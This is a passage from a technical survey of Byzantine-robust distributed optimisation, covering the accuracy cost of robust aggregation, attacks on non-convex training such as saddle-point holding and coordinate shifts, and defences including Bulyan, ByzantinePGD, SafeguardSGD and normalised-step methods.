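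The agreement is suggestive, but the theorem doesn't prove that training had to fail there. It guarantees only that each algorithm fails on some problem with the same B, so another method might have succeeded on these images. In a separate least-squares experiment with 20 honest workers, the upper bound was close to the measured error when Byzantine workers were rare. When they made up more than a quarter of the workers, the bound exceeded the initial loss and so was uninformative.

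### What a defence costs when nobody attacks

A robust rule also reduces accuracy when every worker is honest. Suppose all ten workers in the first example are honest, so the best model is x = 0.2. A rule with a finite κ for two Byzantine workers still ignores the two unusual workers, so training ends at x = 0. The squared gradient there is 0.04, a quarter of the honest workers' spread of 0.16.

In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) prove a lower bound on the error of robust rules when no worker is Byzantine. If a rule can tolerate t Byzantine workers out of n, its worst-case squared error is at least t/(n − t) times the average squared distance of the workers' vectors from their mean. This bound grows with t, and the trimmed mean matches it exactly. The factor is 1 for the geometric median and close to 1 for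 the coordinate-wise median when n is large, regardless of how many Byzantine workers the server expects.

For gradient descent with such a rule, Yang and colleagues show that the squared gradient can stay at a floor proportional to G² · t/(n − t) on non-convex losses. Under the PL condition, the excess loss has a similar floor divided by μ, so neither PL nor convexity removes this error. They prove that these lower bounds are tight.

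Byzantine-robust defences can reduce accuracy even when there are no attackers. When ResNet-20 was trained on CIFAR-10 without attackers and the workers held very different mixes of classes, plain averaging reached about 89% accuracy. MultiKrum set to tolerate seven Byzantine workers reached only about 40%, and the trimmed mean with the same setting fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Mixing the gradients first raised the trimmed mean's accuracy to about 86%, but only when the server set the mixing step to expect a single Byzantine worker, which weakens its protection against more.

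These errors are large for a precaution, but their size depends on the data. If all workers had the same gradient, the error would be zero. Skewed differences between workers cause more error than symmetric ones. For example, if five of the ten workers had their minimum at 0 and five at 1, the trimmed mean would give the correct optimum, 0.5.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extend the analysis to any number of attackers b up to t. The smallest possible coefficient is then t/(n − b − t). For 20 workers it takes these values:

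| Byzantine workers the rule tolerates | None present | Three present |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 1.13 |

With a tolerance of three, most of the worst-case error is possible without an attack. Raising the tolerance to nine when only three workers are Byzantine makes the coefficient about five times as large. In the worst case, eight honest workers and the three Byzantine workers send 0, while nine honest workers send 1. Eleven workers agree on 0, so the rule has to return 0 even though most honest workers sent 1.

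Setting the tolerance too low is worse than setting it too high, because a single enormous value that survives trimming can move the result arbitrarily far. If b is unknown, whoever sets the tolerance must therefore accept either a sure loss of accuracy or the risk of having no protection.

Plain averaging can work better than robust rules against weaker attacks. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* considers malicious workers that can only corrupt the labels of their data, and finds robust rules too conservative when workers hold different data. A gradient computed from wrong labels is usually of ordinary size, so a few such gradients move the average only a little, while a robust rule may discard useful honest gradients in every round. When workers hold similar data, robust rules can do better, as in Yin and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled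 digits.

### Averaging in groups

Some of this loss comes from the rules themselves and is avoidable. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed *bucketing*, in which the server randomly divides the workers' vectors into small groups, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages.

Suppose that of 100 honest workers, 60 send the number 0 and 40 send 1. The median is 0 but the mean is 0.4. If the server forms random groups of five, the typical group contains two ones, so the median of the 20 group averages is usually 0.4. But each Byzantine worker can corrupt a whole group, so the server can tolerate fewer of them, as with the fixed batches of Chen, Su and Xu.

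Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, report that bucketing reduces the remaining error of Krum and the medians to order (b/n)G², the best possible order when heterogeneity is bounded only on average, by G². Nearest-neighbour mixing achieves the same order. According to Allouah and colleagues, mixing's guarantee always holds, whereas bucketing's holds only on average over the random groups.

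The indistinguishability argument applies to both methods. If the server divides the ten workers of the first example into pairs, the two unusual workers affect at most two of the five averages. The other eight workers still determine the median, so training again ends at x = 0, even if the two unusual workers are honest.

The server could avoid choosing between the two answers by clustering the workers and training one model for the eight and another for the two. If the two are Byzantine, only their own model is worthless, and if they are honest, they get a model that suits their data. But workers in different clusters no longer learn from each other, and Byzantine workers can still join the larger cluster by sending similar gradients. The lower bound doesn't apply here because the server no longer produces a single model that minimises F.

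### Honest workers without outliers

The floor can be lower under a stronger assumption about how honest gradients differ. G² limits only their average squared distance from the mean, so a few may be far from the rest. Murata and colleagues assume instead that every honest gradient lies within a distance ζ of ∇F(w). Their method, *Momentum Screening*, then has a floor of order (b/n)²ζ² instead of (b/n)G². For example, if half the honest gradients lie a distance 1 to one side of the mean and half lie a distance 1 to the other, ζ and G are both 1. With 10% Byzantine workers, the floor then falls from the order of 0.1 to 0.01.

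The honest workers send momentum vectors. The server keeps a vector only if at least half of all n vectors, including the vector itself, are within a distance τ of it, and then averages the vectors it kept. Suppose the gradients have no noise and τ = 2ζ. Any two honest vectors are at most 2ζ apart, so the server keeps every honest vector. Because fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, any Byzantine vector the server keeps must be within 2ζ of at least one honest vector, and is therefore at most 3ζ from the honest mean. At most b Byzantine vectors enter the average, so they shift it by at most 3ζ · b/n. Squaring this bound gives the factor (b/n)².

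With noisy gradients, τ also needs a term for the noise that remains in the momentum vectors. The server needs to know roughly how large ζ is, but it doesn't need to know b. If τ is too small, the server discards honest workers, and if τ is too large, it lets more harmful vectors through. Comparing all pairs of vectors is slow when n is large, so Murata and colleagues also give a faster version whose error bound is about 1.5 times as large.

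In the ten-worker example, ζ is 0.75 if the two unusual workers are honest, so τ is 1.5 and all ten vectors pass. Training ends at x = 0.2. This is the optimum if no worker is Byzantine, and it is 0.05 from the optimum if the two unusual workers are honest and two of the others are Byzantine. But if the two unusual workers are Byzantine, the model is 0.2 from the optimum, whereas the median would have no error. Momentum Screening gives up some accuracy when honest workers agree so that it can use their data when they disagree. With a fixed τ it has no finite κ, so the lower bound on a defence's error without attackers doesn't apply to it.

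Leaving out constants, Momentum Screening has a lower floor when b/n is at most (G/ζ)². Murata and colleagues measured ζ/G ratios of roughly 1 to 3 for several neural networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a realistic federated dataset. At a ratio of 3, the floor is lower only if at most 11% of workers are Byzantine. If 19 of 20 honest workers have identical gradients and one has a different gradient, the ratio is about 4.4 and the threshold falls to about 5%. Murata and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no algorithm can achieve an error of lower order than (b/n)²ζ².

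These assumptions allow non-convex losses but require every honest worker's loss to be smooth. They also require light-tailed noise and a bound on the gradient of every individual sample, though the size of that bound barely affects the result. The limit ζ must hold at every w, which excludes the least-squares example with gradients θ and 0 unless the server restricts θ to a bounded region. This requirement also excludes the two-weight network when different workers train it on the targets 1 and −1.

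## What can attackers do when the loss is not convex?

If a loss is smooth but not convex, the proofs guarantee only a small gradient. Gradients are small near saddle points and poor minima as well as near good minima, so attackers can damage a model without violating the guarantee. They can hold it at a saddle point that it would otherwise leave, or push it into a worse minimum where it stays after the attack ends.

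### Holding a model at a saddle point

The loss F(x, y) = x²/2 − y²/2 + y⁴/4 has a saddle point at the origin, where its value is 0, and two minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1), where its value is −0.25. Without attackers, the saddle point barely slows training. Near it, each gradient step with learning rate γ = 0.1 multiplies y by about 1.1, so a model that starts at y = 0.001 passes y = 0.5 after about 70 steps.

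Suppose attackers can shift the server's vector by up to 0.06. At y = 0.05 the gradient's y-entry is about −0.05, so an ordinary step would increase y. The attackers add 0.06, so the server receives about 0.01 and its step reduces y. They can reverse the step in this way wherever y is between −0.06 and 0.06, so the model stays near the origin however long training runs. The norm of its true gradient settles at 0.06 or less, as the theorem guarantees.

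The same error does little harm near a minimum. Attackers can hold the model at y = 0.97 instead of 1, which raises the loss by only 0.001, whereas holding it at the saddle point raises the loss by 0.25. Both outcomes are consistent with the same bound on the gradient. In the earlier example with κ = 0.5 and G = 0.2, the error could be as large as 0.14, more than twice the size required for this attack.

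Ruling out such points requires a condition on curvature. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives, and its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends downward most. A point w is an (ε_g, ε_H)-*second-order stationary point* if ‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ ε_g and λ_min ≥ −ε_H. The origin in the example has λ_min = −1, so it fails the second condition for every ε_H below 1.

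For some losses, every point that passes the test exactly is a global minimum. In the two-weight network, for example, λ_min is −2 at the origin, and every other stationary point is a global minimum. *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) lists several practical problems that have this property, including filling in the missing entries of a matrix.

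Deeper networks can have saddle points with no direction of negative curvature, and a second-order guarantee doesn't exclude these. With a third weight, the toy loss becomes (uvw − 1)², whose gradient and Hessian are both zero at the origin. The origin therefore passes the test for every ε_g and ε_H, although its loss is 1 and the minimum is 0.

### Pushing a model into a worse minimum

Attackers can also influence which minimum the model reaches. Adding 0.1y to the loss above gives a minimum near y = −1.05 with loss −0.35 and another near y = 0.95 with loss −0.15. The gradient opposing a move from the better minimum to the worse one is at most 0.485 in size. Attackers who can shift the server's vector by 0.6 can therefore move the model to the worse minimum, where it stays after they stop. If the loss were convex, gradient descent would then return the model to the lowest loss.

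*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) argues that attackers can make large shifts to a single entry of the gradient when a model has many parameters. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and each entry of an honest gradient typically deviates from the mean by 0.01. The whole gradient then lies about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 from the mean. A false vector that equals the honest mean except for a shift of 10 in one entry is no farther away, even though that shift is 1,000 times the typical deviation. A rule based only on distances can therefore select this vector. The shift that an attacker can make to one entry in this way grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

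In this attack, the Byzantine workers wait for the honest gradients, compute their mean, and find the largest shift they can make to one entry of the mean while the aggregation rule still selects the resulting vector. They all send that vector. Because the copies are at distance zero from each other, their Krum scores are lower, which allows an even larger shift.

They tested the attack on handwritten digits, using a network with about 80,000 parameters and 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine. The attack lasted only 50 rounds, but the model had still not recovered 950 rounds later, whether the server used Krum or a variant of the geometric median that returns one of the workers' vectors. This is good evidence that non-convexity matters, because damage from a short attack on a strongly convex loss would fade quickly. One way an attack can do lasting damage to a network is by making a ReLU unit's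 input negative on every example. The unit then gets no gradient from the data, so training can't easily revive it.

On CIFAR-10, with 18 of 39 workers Byzantine and attacking throughout, accuracy with Krum was 33% lower after 1,000 rounds, and the median variant produced no useful model. With nine of 39 workers Byzantine, both rules failed on the digits at an initial step size of 1. At 0.2 they withstood the attack, but training was very slow. El Mhamdi and colleagues claim that a single Byzantine worker is enough to defeat these rules, but at least 23% of the workers in their experiments were Byzantine.

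Their defence, *Bulyan*, adds a check on each parameter. The server uses Krum or a similar rule to select one vector, then repeats this on the remaining vectors until it has selected n − 2b. For each parameter, it then averages the n − 4b values closest to the median of the selected vectors. With 39 workers and b = 9, it selects 21 vectors and averages three values per parameter. At most nine of the 21 vectors are Byzantine, so the median lies within the range of the honest values, and if a vector has a single extreme entry, the server discards that entry. In the experiments with nine Byzantine workers, Bulyan was as accurate as averaging the honest gradients alone.

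Bulyan requires n ≥ 4b + 3, so with 20 workers it tolerates four attackers, while Krum tolerates eight. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each entry of Bulyan's output differs from an honest worker's by the order of σ/√d on average, where d is the number of parameters. Their proof divides the total noise evenly between the parameters, so a parameter with unusually noisy gradients could have a larger error. Even if the noise is evenly distributed, small errors in all d entries can add up to a vector of length σ. Bulyan therefore blocks large shifts in single parameters but not the saddle point attack, which needs only a small error in the right direction.

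### Escaping with larger perturbations

Without Byzantine workers, a common way to escape a saddle point is to move the model to a random nearby point and continue gradient descent. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* calculates how often attackers can defeat this. In the example, they can stop the model from escaping if the random point has |y| below 0.06. They always succeed if the server picks a point within 0.06 of the saddle point. They succeed about 72% of the time if it picks one within 0.1, and about 13% of the time within 0.6. Five independent escape attempts from random points within 0.6 would all fail only about once in 30,000 trials.

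The paper's algorithm, ByzantinePGD, uses larger perturbations and repeated attempts. It assumes that the server's aggregated gradient is within Δ of the true gradient everywhere, and works as follows.

1. The server takes steps of 1/L along the aggregated gradient until that gradient is no longer than 3Δ. The true gradient is then at most 4Δ long.
2. It saves the model and moves to a random point within a distance r of it.
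3. It takes a limited number of further steps from there. If the model moves a distance R from the random point, the server concludes that it has escaped and returns to step 1 from the new position.
4. If the model doesn't move that far, the server goes back to the saved model and tries another random point. After a set number of failed attempts, it returns the saved model.

The server measures distance because it cannot reliably measure the loss. Attackers can contribute at most Δ/L to the distance moved in each step. The algorithm sets R and the number of steps so that a model can move a distance R only if the true gradients along the way are much larger than Δ. Such gradients outweigh the error, so the loss must have fallen.

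The proof requires F to be L-smooth and its Hessian to be ρ-Lipschitz, meaning the Hessian changes by at most ρ times the distance moved. With high probability, the returned model has a gradient of length at most 4Δ and a λ_min of at least about −Δ^(2/5)d^(1/5), ignoring constants and logarithms. This takes on the order of 1/Δ² rounds, about as many as finding a small gradient alone.

The constants make this guarantee impractical. The full bound on λ_min is at least 1,900L · log(10/Δ) times the expression above. The curvature of an L-smooth function is never below −L, so even with a single parameter the bound adds no information unless Δ is below about 10⁻¹². The researchers did not try to optimise the constants, and the theorem is more useful as a description of how the error scales.

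They also prove that no algorithm that uses only gradients with error Δ can guarantee a λ_min above −√Δ/2. For example, the function 0.001 cos(10y) has a slope of at most 0.01 but a curvature of −0.1 at its peaks. If Δ = 0.01, attackers can cancel the slope everywhere, so the server always receives zero and has no way to avoid the peaks. It is unknown whether any algorithm can reach the √Δ limit.

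The size of Δ depends on the aggregation rule. The paper compares three rules, assuming that all data come from one distribution and each of the n workers has s data points. One, *iterative filtering*, finds directions in which the vectors vary unusually widely and removes outliers along them. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and its example has 10,000 parameters and 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, with 10,000 data points per worker.

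| Rule | Error from attackers | Error from limited data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | (b/n)√(d/s) | d/√(ns) + √d/s | 0.1 + 10 |
| Trimmed mean | (b/n)d/√s | d/√(ns) | 10 + 10 |
| Iterative filtering | √(b/n)/√s | √(d/(ns)) | 0.003 + 0.1 |

Iterative filtering keeps the attackers' contribution from growing with the number of parameters, which answers El Mhamdi and colleagues' argument about dimension. The theorem holds when at most a quarter of the workers are Byzantine.

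The bound on curvature still contains d^(1/5), which is about 16 for a million parameters. Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues remove this factor by robustly estimating the Hessian as well as the gradient. Their method works on a central dataset in which an attacker has replaced a fraction of the points. It needs a number of data points proportional to d², or about 10¹² for a million parameters, which limits it to small models. They give evidence that no efficient algorithm can succeed with fewer.

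### Catching attackers over two time windows

ByzantinePGD needs accurate gradients in every round. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) removes this requirement with *SafeguardSGD*, which compares workers' running totals as ByzantineSGD does but doesn't require convexity. For each worker, the server sums gradients over a short time window and a long one, restarting each sum when its window ends. In every round, the server does the following:

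- For each window, it picks a reference sum that lies within a threshold of more than half of the workers' sums.
- It permanently excludes any worker whose sum is more than twice the threshold from the reference in either window.
- It averages the remaining workers' gradients, adds a little random noise and takes a step.

As in ByzantineSGD, the thresholds grow with the square root of the window's length, so a constant push eventually crosses them.

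The proof has to limit the harm done by workers that stay below the thresholds. If they shift the average gradient by pₜ in round t, the harm depends on the inner product of pₜ with the true gradient ∇F(wₜ), which the server doesn't know. ByzantineSGD used convexity to get around this. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead use the fact that, if the Hessian H changes slowly, then over a short window

∇F(wₜ) ≈ ∇F(w₀) + H(wₜ − w₀).

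The vector ∇F(w₀) is the same throughout the window, so its part of the harm depends only on the sum of the pushes. The displacement wₜ − w₀ is partly the result of earlier pushes, so the rest of the harm involves products of pushes with one another. In the simple case where H is the identity matrix, these products also add up to something the sum controls, because

2 · (sum of ⟨pₖ, pₜ⟩ over all k < t) = ‖sum of all pₜ‖² − (sum of ‖pₜ‖²).

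The thresholds limit the sum of the pushes, and thereby the harm.

Two windows are necessary because the model leaves a gently curved saddle point slowly. The short window, of about 1/γ rounds, is enough to show that the loss falls where the gradient is large. Escaping a saddle point with curvature −√ε takes about 1/(γ√ε) rounds, so for ε = 0.01 the long window is ten times as long as the short one.

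For any ε, the method reaches points with ‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ ε and λ_min ≥ −√ε within about

((b/n)² + 1/n) · d · (F(w₁) − F\*) / ε⁴

rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. Unlike ByzantinePGD, it has no error floor, because honest errors average out over time. The factor d disappears if a small gradient is enough. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, an initial gap of 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 200 rounds for a small gradient but 200 million for a second-order stationary point of a million-parameter model. The guarantee covers a constant fraction of the rounds but doesn't identify them.

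The theorem assumes that both F and its gradient are smooth in the sense above. Like ByzantineSGD, it also assumes that honest gradients are correct on average and have a fixed maximum error. Karimireddy and colleagues' analysis of worker momentum assumes only bounded variance, but it guarantees only a small gradient.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested the method by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. The table gives accuracy in percent. For comparison, SGD with only the honest workers reached 91.7%. Krum's column uses runs with three Byzantine workers because four exceed its limit. The defence Zeno scores each gradient using a few data points on the server.

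| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts that pass as noise | 92 | 22 | 22 | 33 |
| Reversed gradients | 92 | 60 | 71 | 22 |
| Wrong labels | 92 | 83 | 84 | 92 |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91 | 74 | 79 | 77 |
| Reversed gradients scaled by 0.6 | 89 | 23 | 29 | 74 |
| Reversed gradients scaled by 0.7 | 92 | 20 | 25 | 33 |

The last two attacks were designed specifically against SafeguardSGD. At a scale of 0.6, the attackers stay just below the thresholds, so the server catches none of them and the model loses about two percentage points of accuracy. At 0.7, the server begins to catch some. It also fails to catch workers that send wrong labels or old gradients, but these workers do no measurable harm.

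These results depend on well-chosen thresholds, which the researchers set with a preliminary run on an honest worker. A server with no worker known to be honest would need another way to set them. The experiments also provide little evidence about saddle points, because a version with a single window did about as well against most attacks. When Allen-Zhu and colleagues ran ByzantineSGD on the same task, a simple attack made it exclude most of the honest workers, diverge or settle on a very poor model, so its reliance on convexity matters in practice.

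### Does gradient noise solve the problem?

One objection is that saddle points rarely trap SGD. *Distributed Learning in Non-Convex Environments* (2019) explains that a saddle point with a direction of negative curvature is unstable, so the model almost surely escapes under small random disturbances. *Convergence Analysis of Noisy Distributed Gradient Descent for Non-convex Optimization* (2025) proves that distributed gradient descent with added noise reaches an approximate second-order stationary point with high probability. Allen-Zhu and colleagues themselves say that SGD's own noise is usually enough to escape saddle points in practice, although their theorem requires more noise.

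This experience comes from training without attackers, but attackers can remove the instability. In the first example, an error of 0.06 turns the downhill slope on each side of the saddle point into a ridge. The model has to climb an effective height of 0.0018, reached at y = 0.06 or y = −0.06, to escape. According to a standard estimate for random motion, this multiplies the escape time by roughly exp(0.0036/(γv²)), where γ is the step size and v is the standard deviation of the noise in the y-entry of the server's vector. For v = 0.5, the factor is about 4 with γ = 0.01 but almost 2 million with γ = 0.001. Without attackers, the smaller step size would increase the number of rounds only slightly more than tenfold. The small steps that the convergence proofs use to suppress noise therefore also make escape by noise much less likely.

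Extra noise in the workers' gradients isn't an easy remedy either, because it increases the error that attackers can cause. With 17 honest workers, the random error in their mean gradient is typically σ/√17, or 0.24σ, while the bound proven for the Huber-type rule with three attackers allows an error of up to 0.74σ. The random error also spreads over all the parameters, whereas attackers can concentrate theirs in the one direction that leads away from the saddle point. Noise that the server adds after aggregation doesn't have this drawback, which is why ByzantinePGD and SafeguardSGD use it.

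Worker momentum may also help, because it brings the honest vectors closer together in each round while leaving the total random movement over many rounds about the same. That it helps is a conjecture, since the known guarantees for momentum cover only the gradient.

The practical importance of saddle point attacks is uncertain. Attackers would have to find the right direction and keep pushing in it, which the usual worst-case assumptions allow, but real attackers may find this difficult. The evidence that they could hold a model at a saddle point comes from constructed examples with one or two parameters. El Mhamdi and colleagues' experiments give stronger evidence that bad regions in general are dangerous, since their attack did lasting damage to a trained network without looking for saddle points.

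### When workers hold different data

SafeguardSGD's guarantee depends on all honest workers estimating the same gradient. In the last section's example of ten workers, the two unusual workers' gradients always differ from the others' by 1. Over T rounds, their sums differ by T, while the thresholds grow only as √T, so the server would eventually exclude the two unusual workers permanently, even if they were honest. If the thresholds were loose enough to keep them, attackers could shift their own gradients by the same amount without being excluded.

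ByzantinePGD depends less on this assumption, because its main theorem requires only a bound on the error of the aggregated gradient. If workers send exact gradients and B is zero, the robustness coefficient gives Δ = √κ · G. The theorem then gives a second-order guarantee for heterogeneous data, in which the gradient's length is at most 4√κ · G and the negative curvature is at most of order (κG²d)^(1/5). But the constants are as large as before, so this guarantee is informative only if the workers' gradients are almost identical.

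*Escaping Saddle Points in Distributed Newton's Method with Communication Efficiency* (Ghosh, Maity and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for workers with different data. Each worker uses its gradient and Hessian to approximate its loss, adding a cubic penalty on long steps, and sends the server the step that minimises this approximation. The server discards the longest steps, a fixed fraction of the total, and averages the rest. Over T iterations, the gradient's length falls in proportion to 1/T^(2/3), compared with 1/√T for ByzantinePGD. In experiments on logistic regression and a non-convex regression problem, ByzantinePGD needed 25% more iterations.

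Using curvature doesn't remove the error that heterogeneity causes, because the lower bounds in the last section apply even when the server has full access to every worker's loss function. Gaucher and colleagues say that a group of Byzantine-robust second-order methods from 2020 converges only if heterogeneity is very low.

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to prove a second-order guarantee for Byzantine-robust training with heterogeneous data. The analysis by Ruan and colleagues covers heterogeneous data but bounds only the gradient, or the loss if the PL condition holds. *Negative Curvature Methods with High-Probability Complexity Guarantees for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) gives methods that reach second-order stationary points with inexact gradients and Hessians, up to an error that depends on the noise. However, it studies general optimisation without Byzantine workers.

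Heterogeneity can make it impossible to tell a saddle point from a minimum. Suppose that two of ten workers are Byzantine and that, near y = 0, eight workers report the loss y²/2 and two report −5y²/2. If the two workers reporting −5y²/2 are Byzantine, the honest average is y²/2, and training should stay at y = 0. If they are honest and two of the other eight are Byzantine, the honest average is −y²/4, and training should move away from y = 0. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so no test of curvature can be right in both.

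## What changes when the loss is not smooth?

The attacks in the last section succeed even on smooth losses. Neural network losses are also often not smooth, because the gradient changes faster as the weights grow or because the loss has kinks where the gradient jumps. Without a global limit on curvature, a single push from an attacker can make training diverge, but steps of fixed length prevent this. Kinks invalidate the usual proof, but a kink at a minimum can stop attackers from moving that minimum.

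### How one push can make training diverge

The loss F(x) = x⁴/4 has gradient x³, so a gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies x by 1 − 0.1x². From x = 4, x moves to −2.4, then to −1.02, and converges to the minimum at 0. From x = 5, it moves to −7.5, 34.7 and −4,139, and diverges. Starting points closer to 0 than √20, or about 4.47, converge, and those farther away diverge.

Suppose the loss is x⁴/4, the step size is 0.1 and the model is at x = 4. Attackers shift the server's gradient estimate from 64 to 85 in a single round, which moves the model to −4.5. Even if every worker is honest from then on, the model goes to 4.6, −5.2, 8.9, −61 and then beyond 22,000. The error was only about a third the size of the true gradient. On an L-smooth loss with a step size of at most 1/L, the loss falls whenever the error is smaller than the gradient, so an error of this relative size would not have stopped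 it from falling.

A smaller step moves the boundary outwards but doesn't remove it. With a step of 0.01 the boundary is at 14.1, and an error of 1,800 at x = 4 is enough to push x across it. The server therefore needs a bound on the errors to choose a safe step. The robustness coefficient gives a bound in terms of the spread of the honest gradients, but on a loss like this the spread may itself grow with x.

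A weaker condition than L-smoothness covers this example. A function is *(L₀, L₁)-smooth* if

‖∇F(w) − ∇F(v)‖ ≤ (L₀ + L₁M)‖w − v‖,

where M is the largest gradient norm on the line between w and v. With L₁ = 0 this is ordinary smoothness. If F has second derivatives, the condition means that the curvature at w is at most L₀ + L₁‖∇F(w)‖. The curvature of x⁴/4 is 3x², which never exceeds 4 + |x|³, so L₀ = 4 and L₁ = 1 are enough. The function eˣ also qualifies, because its curvature equals its gradient.

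*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) attributes the condition to the observation that, in deep learning, curvature often grows in proportion to the gradient along the path that training takes. This need not hold away from that path. For example, the two-weight network with loss (uv − 1)² has a minimum at (0.01, 100), where the gradient is zero but the curvature in one direction is 20,000. At another minimum, (0.001, 1,000), the curvature reaches 2 million. No L₀ is large enough for all of the network's minima, so even this small network is (L₀, L₁)-smooth only within a bounded region.

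### Steps of fixed length

Bolatov and colleagues propose a defence for such losses called *Byz-NSGDM*. The honest workers send momentum vectors, and the server combines them with a robust aggregation rule to get a vector R. It then replaces w with

w − γR/‖R‖,

so every step has length γ. Attackers can change the direction of a step but not its length. On the quartic loss, with γ = 0.1, a model at x = 5 reaches the minimum in 50 honest steps. If attackers reverse the direction in one round, they set the model back by 0.1.

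To see how the proof works, let e = R − ∇F(w) be the server's error. The component of the true gradient along R is at least ‖∇F(w)‖ − 2‖e‖, so a short step lowers the loss by about γ(‖∇F(w)‖ − 2‖e‖) before curvature is taken into account. Curvature can then add about

(γ²/2)(L₀ + L₁‖∇F(w)‖).

The L₁ term and the progress both grow with the gradient norm, and the progress is always larger if γ is well below 1/L₁. An ordinary gradient step has length γ‖∇F(w)‖, so its L₁ term would grow with the cube of the gradient norm and exceed the progress once the gradient is large enough.

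However, the steps don't get shorter near a minimum, so the server has to shrink γ. For a run of K rounds, the theorem uses a γ proportional to 1/K^(3/4) and a weight of about 1/√K on the latest gradient in the momentum. The smallest expected gradient norm across the rounds is then at most a constant times 1/K^(1/4), plus 4κζ, which doesn't shrink as K grows. Halving the first term takes sixteen times as many rounds, as with ordinary worker momentum on smooth losses.

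In this floor, ζ bounds heterogeneity as G does when B = 0. Here κ limits the error itself to κ times the honest vectors' average distance from their mean, whereas the usual robustness coefficient limits the squared error. For κ = 0.7 and ζ = 0.2, the floor is 0.56. The basic proof for smooth losses and exact gradients would give at most 0.14 for the same rule. The theorem gives only an upper bound, although Bolatov and colleagues call their floor irreducible. They list a tighter description of it as future work.

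The theorem also still assumes that honest workers' gradients stay within a fixed average distance ζ of their mean everywhere, which fits badly with fast-growing gradients. If one worker has the loss x⁴/4 and another has x⁴/2, their gradients are each |x|³/2 from the mean, so no finite ζ works for all x. Yang, Shi and Li's earlier analysis of a closely related method was more restrictive, since it assumed L-smoothness and identical data distributions. Bolatov and colleagues add that measuring the step in a different norm gives a Byzantine-robust version of Muon, a recent optimiser for neural networks.

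The experiments compared Byz-NSGDM with momentum SGD using constant or shrinking step sizes, on 20 workers, three of them Byzantine. All methods applied nearest-neighbour mixing before aggregating with Krum, the geometric median or a coordinate-wise rule. In the digits task, each worker had examples of only a few digits. In the quartic task, the loss was ‖x‖⁴ with ten parameters, and each honest worker added its own fixed shift to the gradient.

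| Task | Constant steps | Shrinking steps | Byz-NSGDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, attackers reverse gradients: accuracy | 76.5–78.8% | 81.8% | 86.0–86.1% |
| Quartic: final gradient norm, in millionths | 13–14 | 40–90 | 6–7 |

On the digits, the advantage appeared only against reversed gradients. When attackers used wrong labels, or behaved honestly for 50 rounds and then sent −2 times the average honest gradient, all three methods reached between 88% and 96% accuracy. The third task was to train a small GPT, with about 400,000 parameters, to predict characters in Shakespeare. All methods lowered its perplexity from over 60 to about 10–12. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next character is as hard as guessing among 10 equally likely ones. Byz-NSGDM was the best or close to it in most cases.

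The quartic results do not test the theorem's floor. The workers' shifts had a typical length of 0.1, and with three attackers among 20 the theorem's κ is at least 0.46 for any rule, so the floor is at least 0.18. All the methods ended at most 1/2,000 of that floor, so the attacks were far from the worst case. The experiment also did not show the divergence that motivates the method, since the researchers tuned the step size separately for each configuration and constant steps also converged. They used a different step-size schedule from the theorem's, with momentum fixed at 0.9.

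### What a kink takes away

Normalised steps do not restore the proof if the loss has kinks, because their analysis assumes (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, which requires a continuous gradient. The gradient of |x| changes by 2 whenever a step crosses zero, however short the step.

When the loss is not smooth, the descent argument can fail even without attackers. With the loss |x| and a step size of 0.1, an exact gradient step from x = 0.01 leads to x = −0.09, where the loss is nine times as high. From x = 0.05, the model alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. The gradient has length 1 at both x = 0.000001 and x = 1,000,000, so its length doesn't indicate how close the model is to the minimum. Such steps therefore can't guarantee that the gradient becomes small, and a server can't use the gradient to decide when to stop.

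The jump also breaks the bound on momentum's lag, which the usual proof needs, but the method can still work. In this example, with β = 0.9, the model goes at most about 3.4γ past zero before turning back, and this distance vanishes as γ shrinks.

Kinks can also make honest workers send very different gradients when their data are nearly identical. Suppose two honest workers have losses |x − 0.01| and |x + 0.01|. Between the two kinks they send −1 and 1, each a distance 1 from the mean. With the smooth losses (x − 0.01)²/2 and (x + 0.01)²/2, that distance would be 0.01. Robust aggregation depends on honest vectors being close together. Similar data often ensure this when losses are smooth, but with kinks G can stay large however similar the data are. In this example the gradients disagree only in a region 0.02 wide, so attackers gain little, but a bound proved with the same G everywhere would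 not reflect this.

### What a sharp minimum gives back

If attackers add a constant error e to the server's vector, training behaves as if the loss were F(x) + ex. For x²/2, this moves the minimum to −e. For |x|, the minimum stays at zero if |e| < 1, because the combined slope is still negative to the left of zero and positive to the right. The table shows where training settles with very short steps, and how far the true loss there is above its minimum.

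| Loss | Error of 0.1 | Error of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | Stays at the minimum | Moves away without limit |
| x²/2 | 0.1 away, excess loss 0.005 | 1.5 away, excess loss 1.13 |
| x⁴/4 | 0.46 away, excess loss 0.012 | 1.14 away, excess loss 0.43 |

A sharp minimum thus protects completely against small errors but not at all against large ones. The quartic, which is smooth and very flat near its minimum, does worst under the small error.

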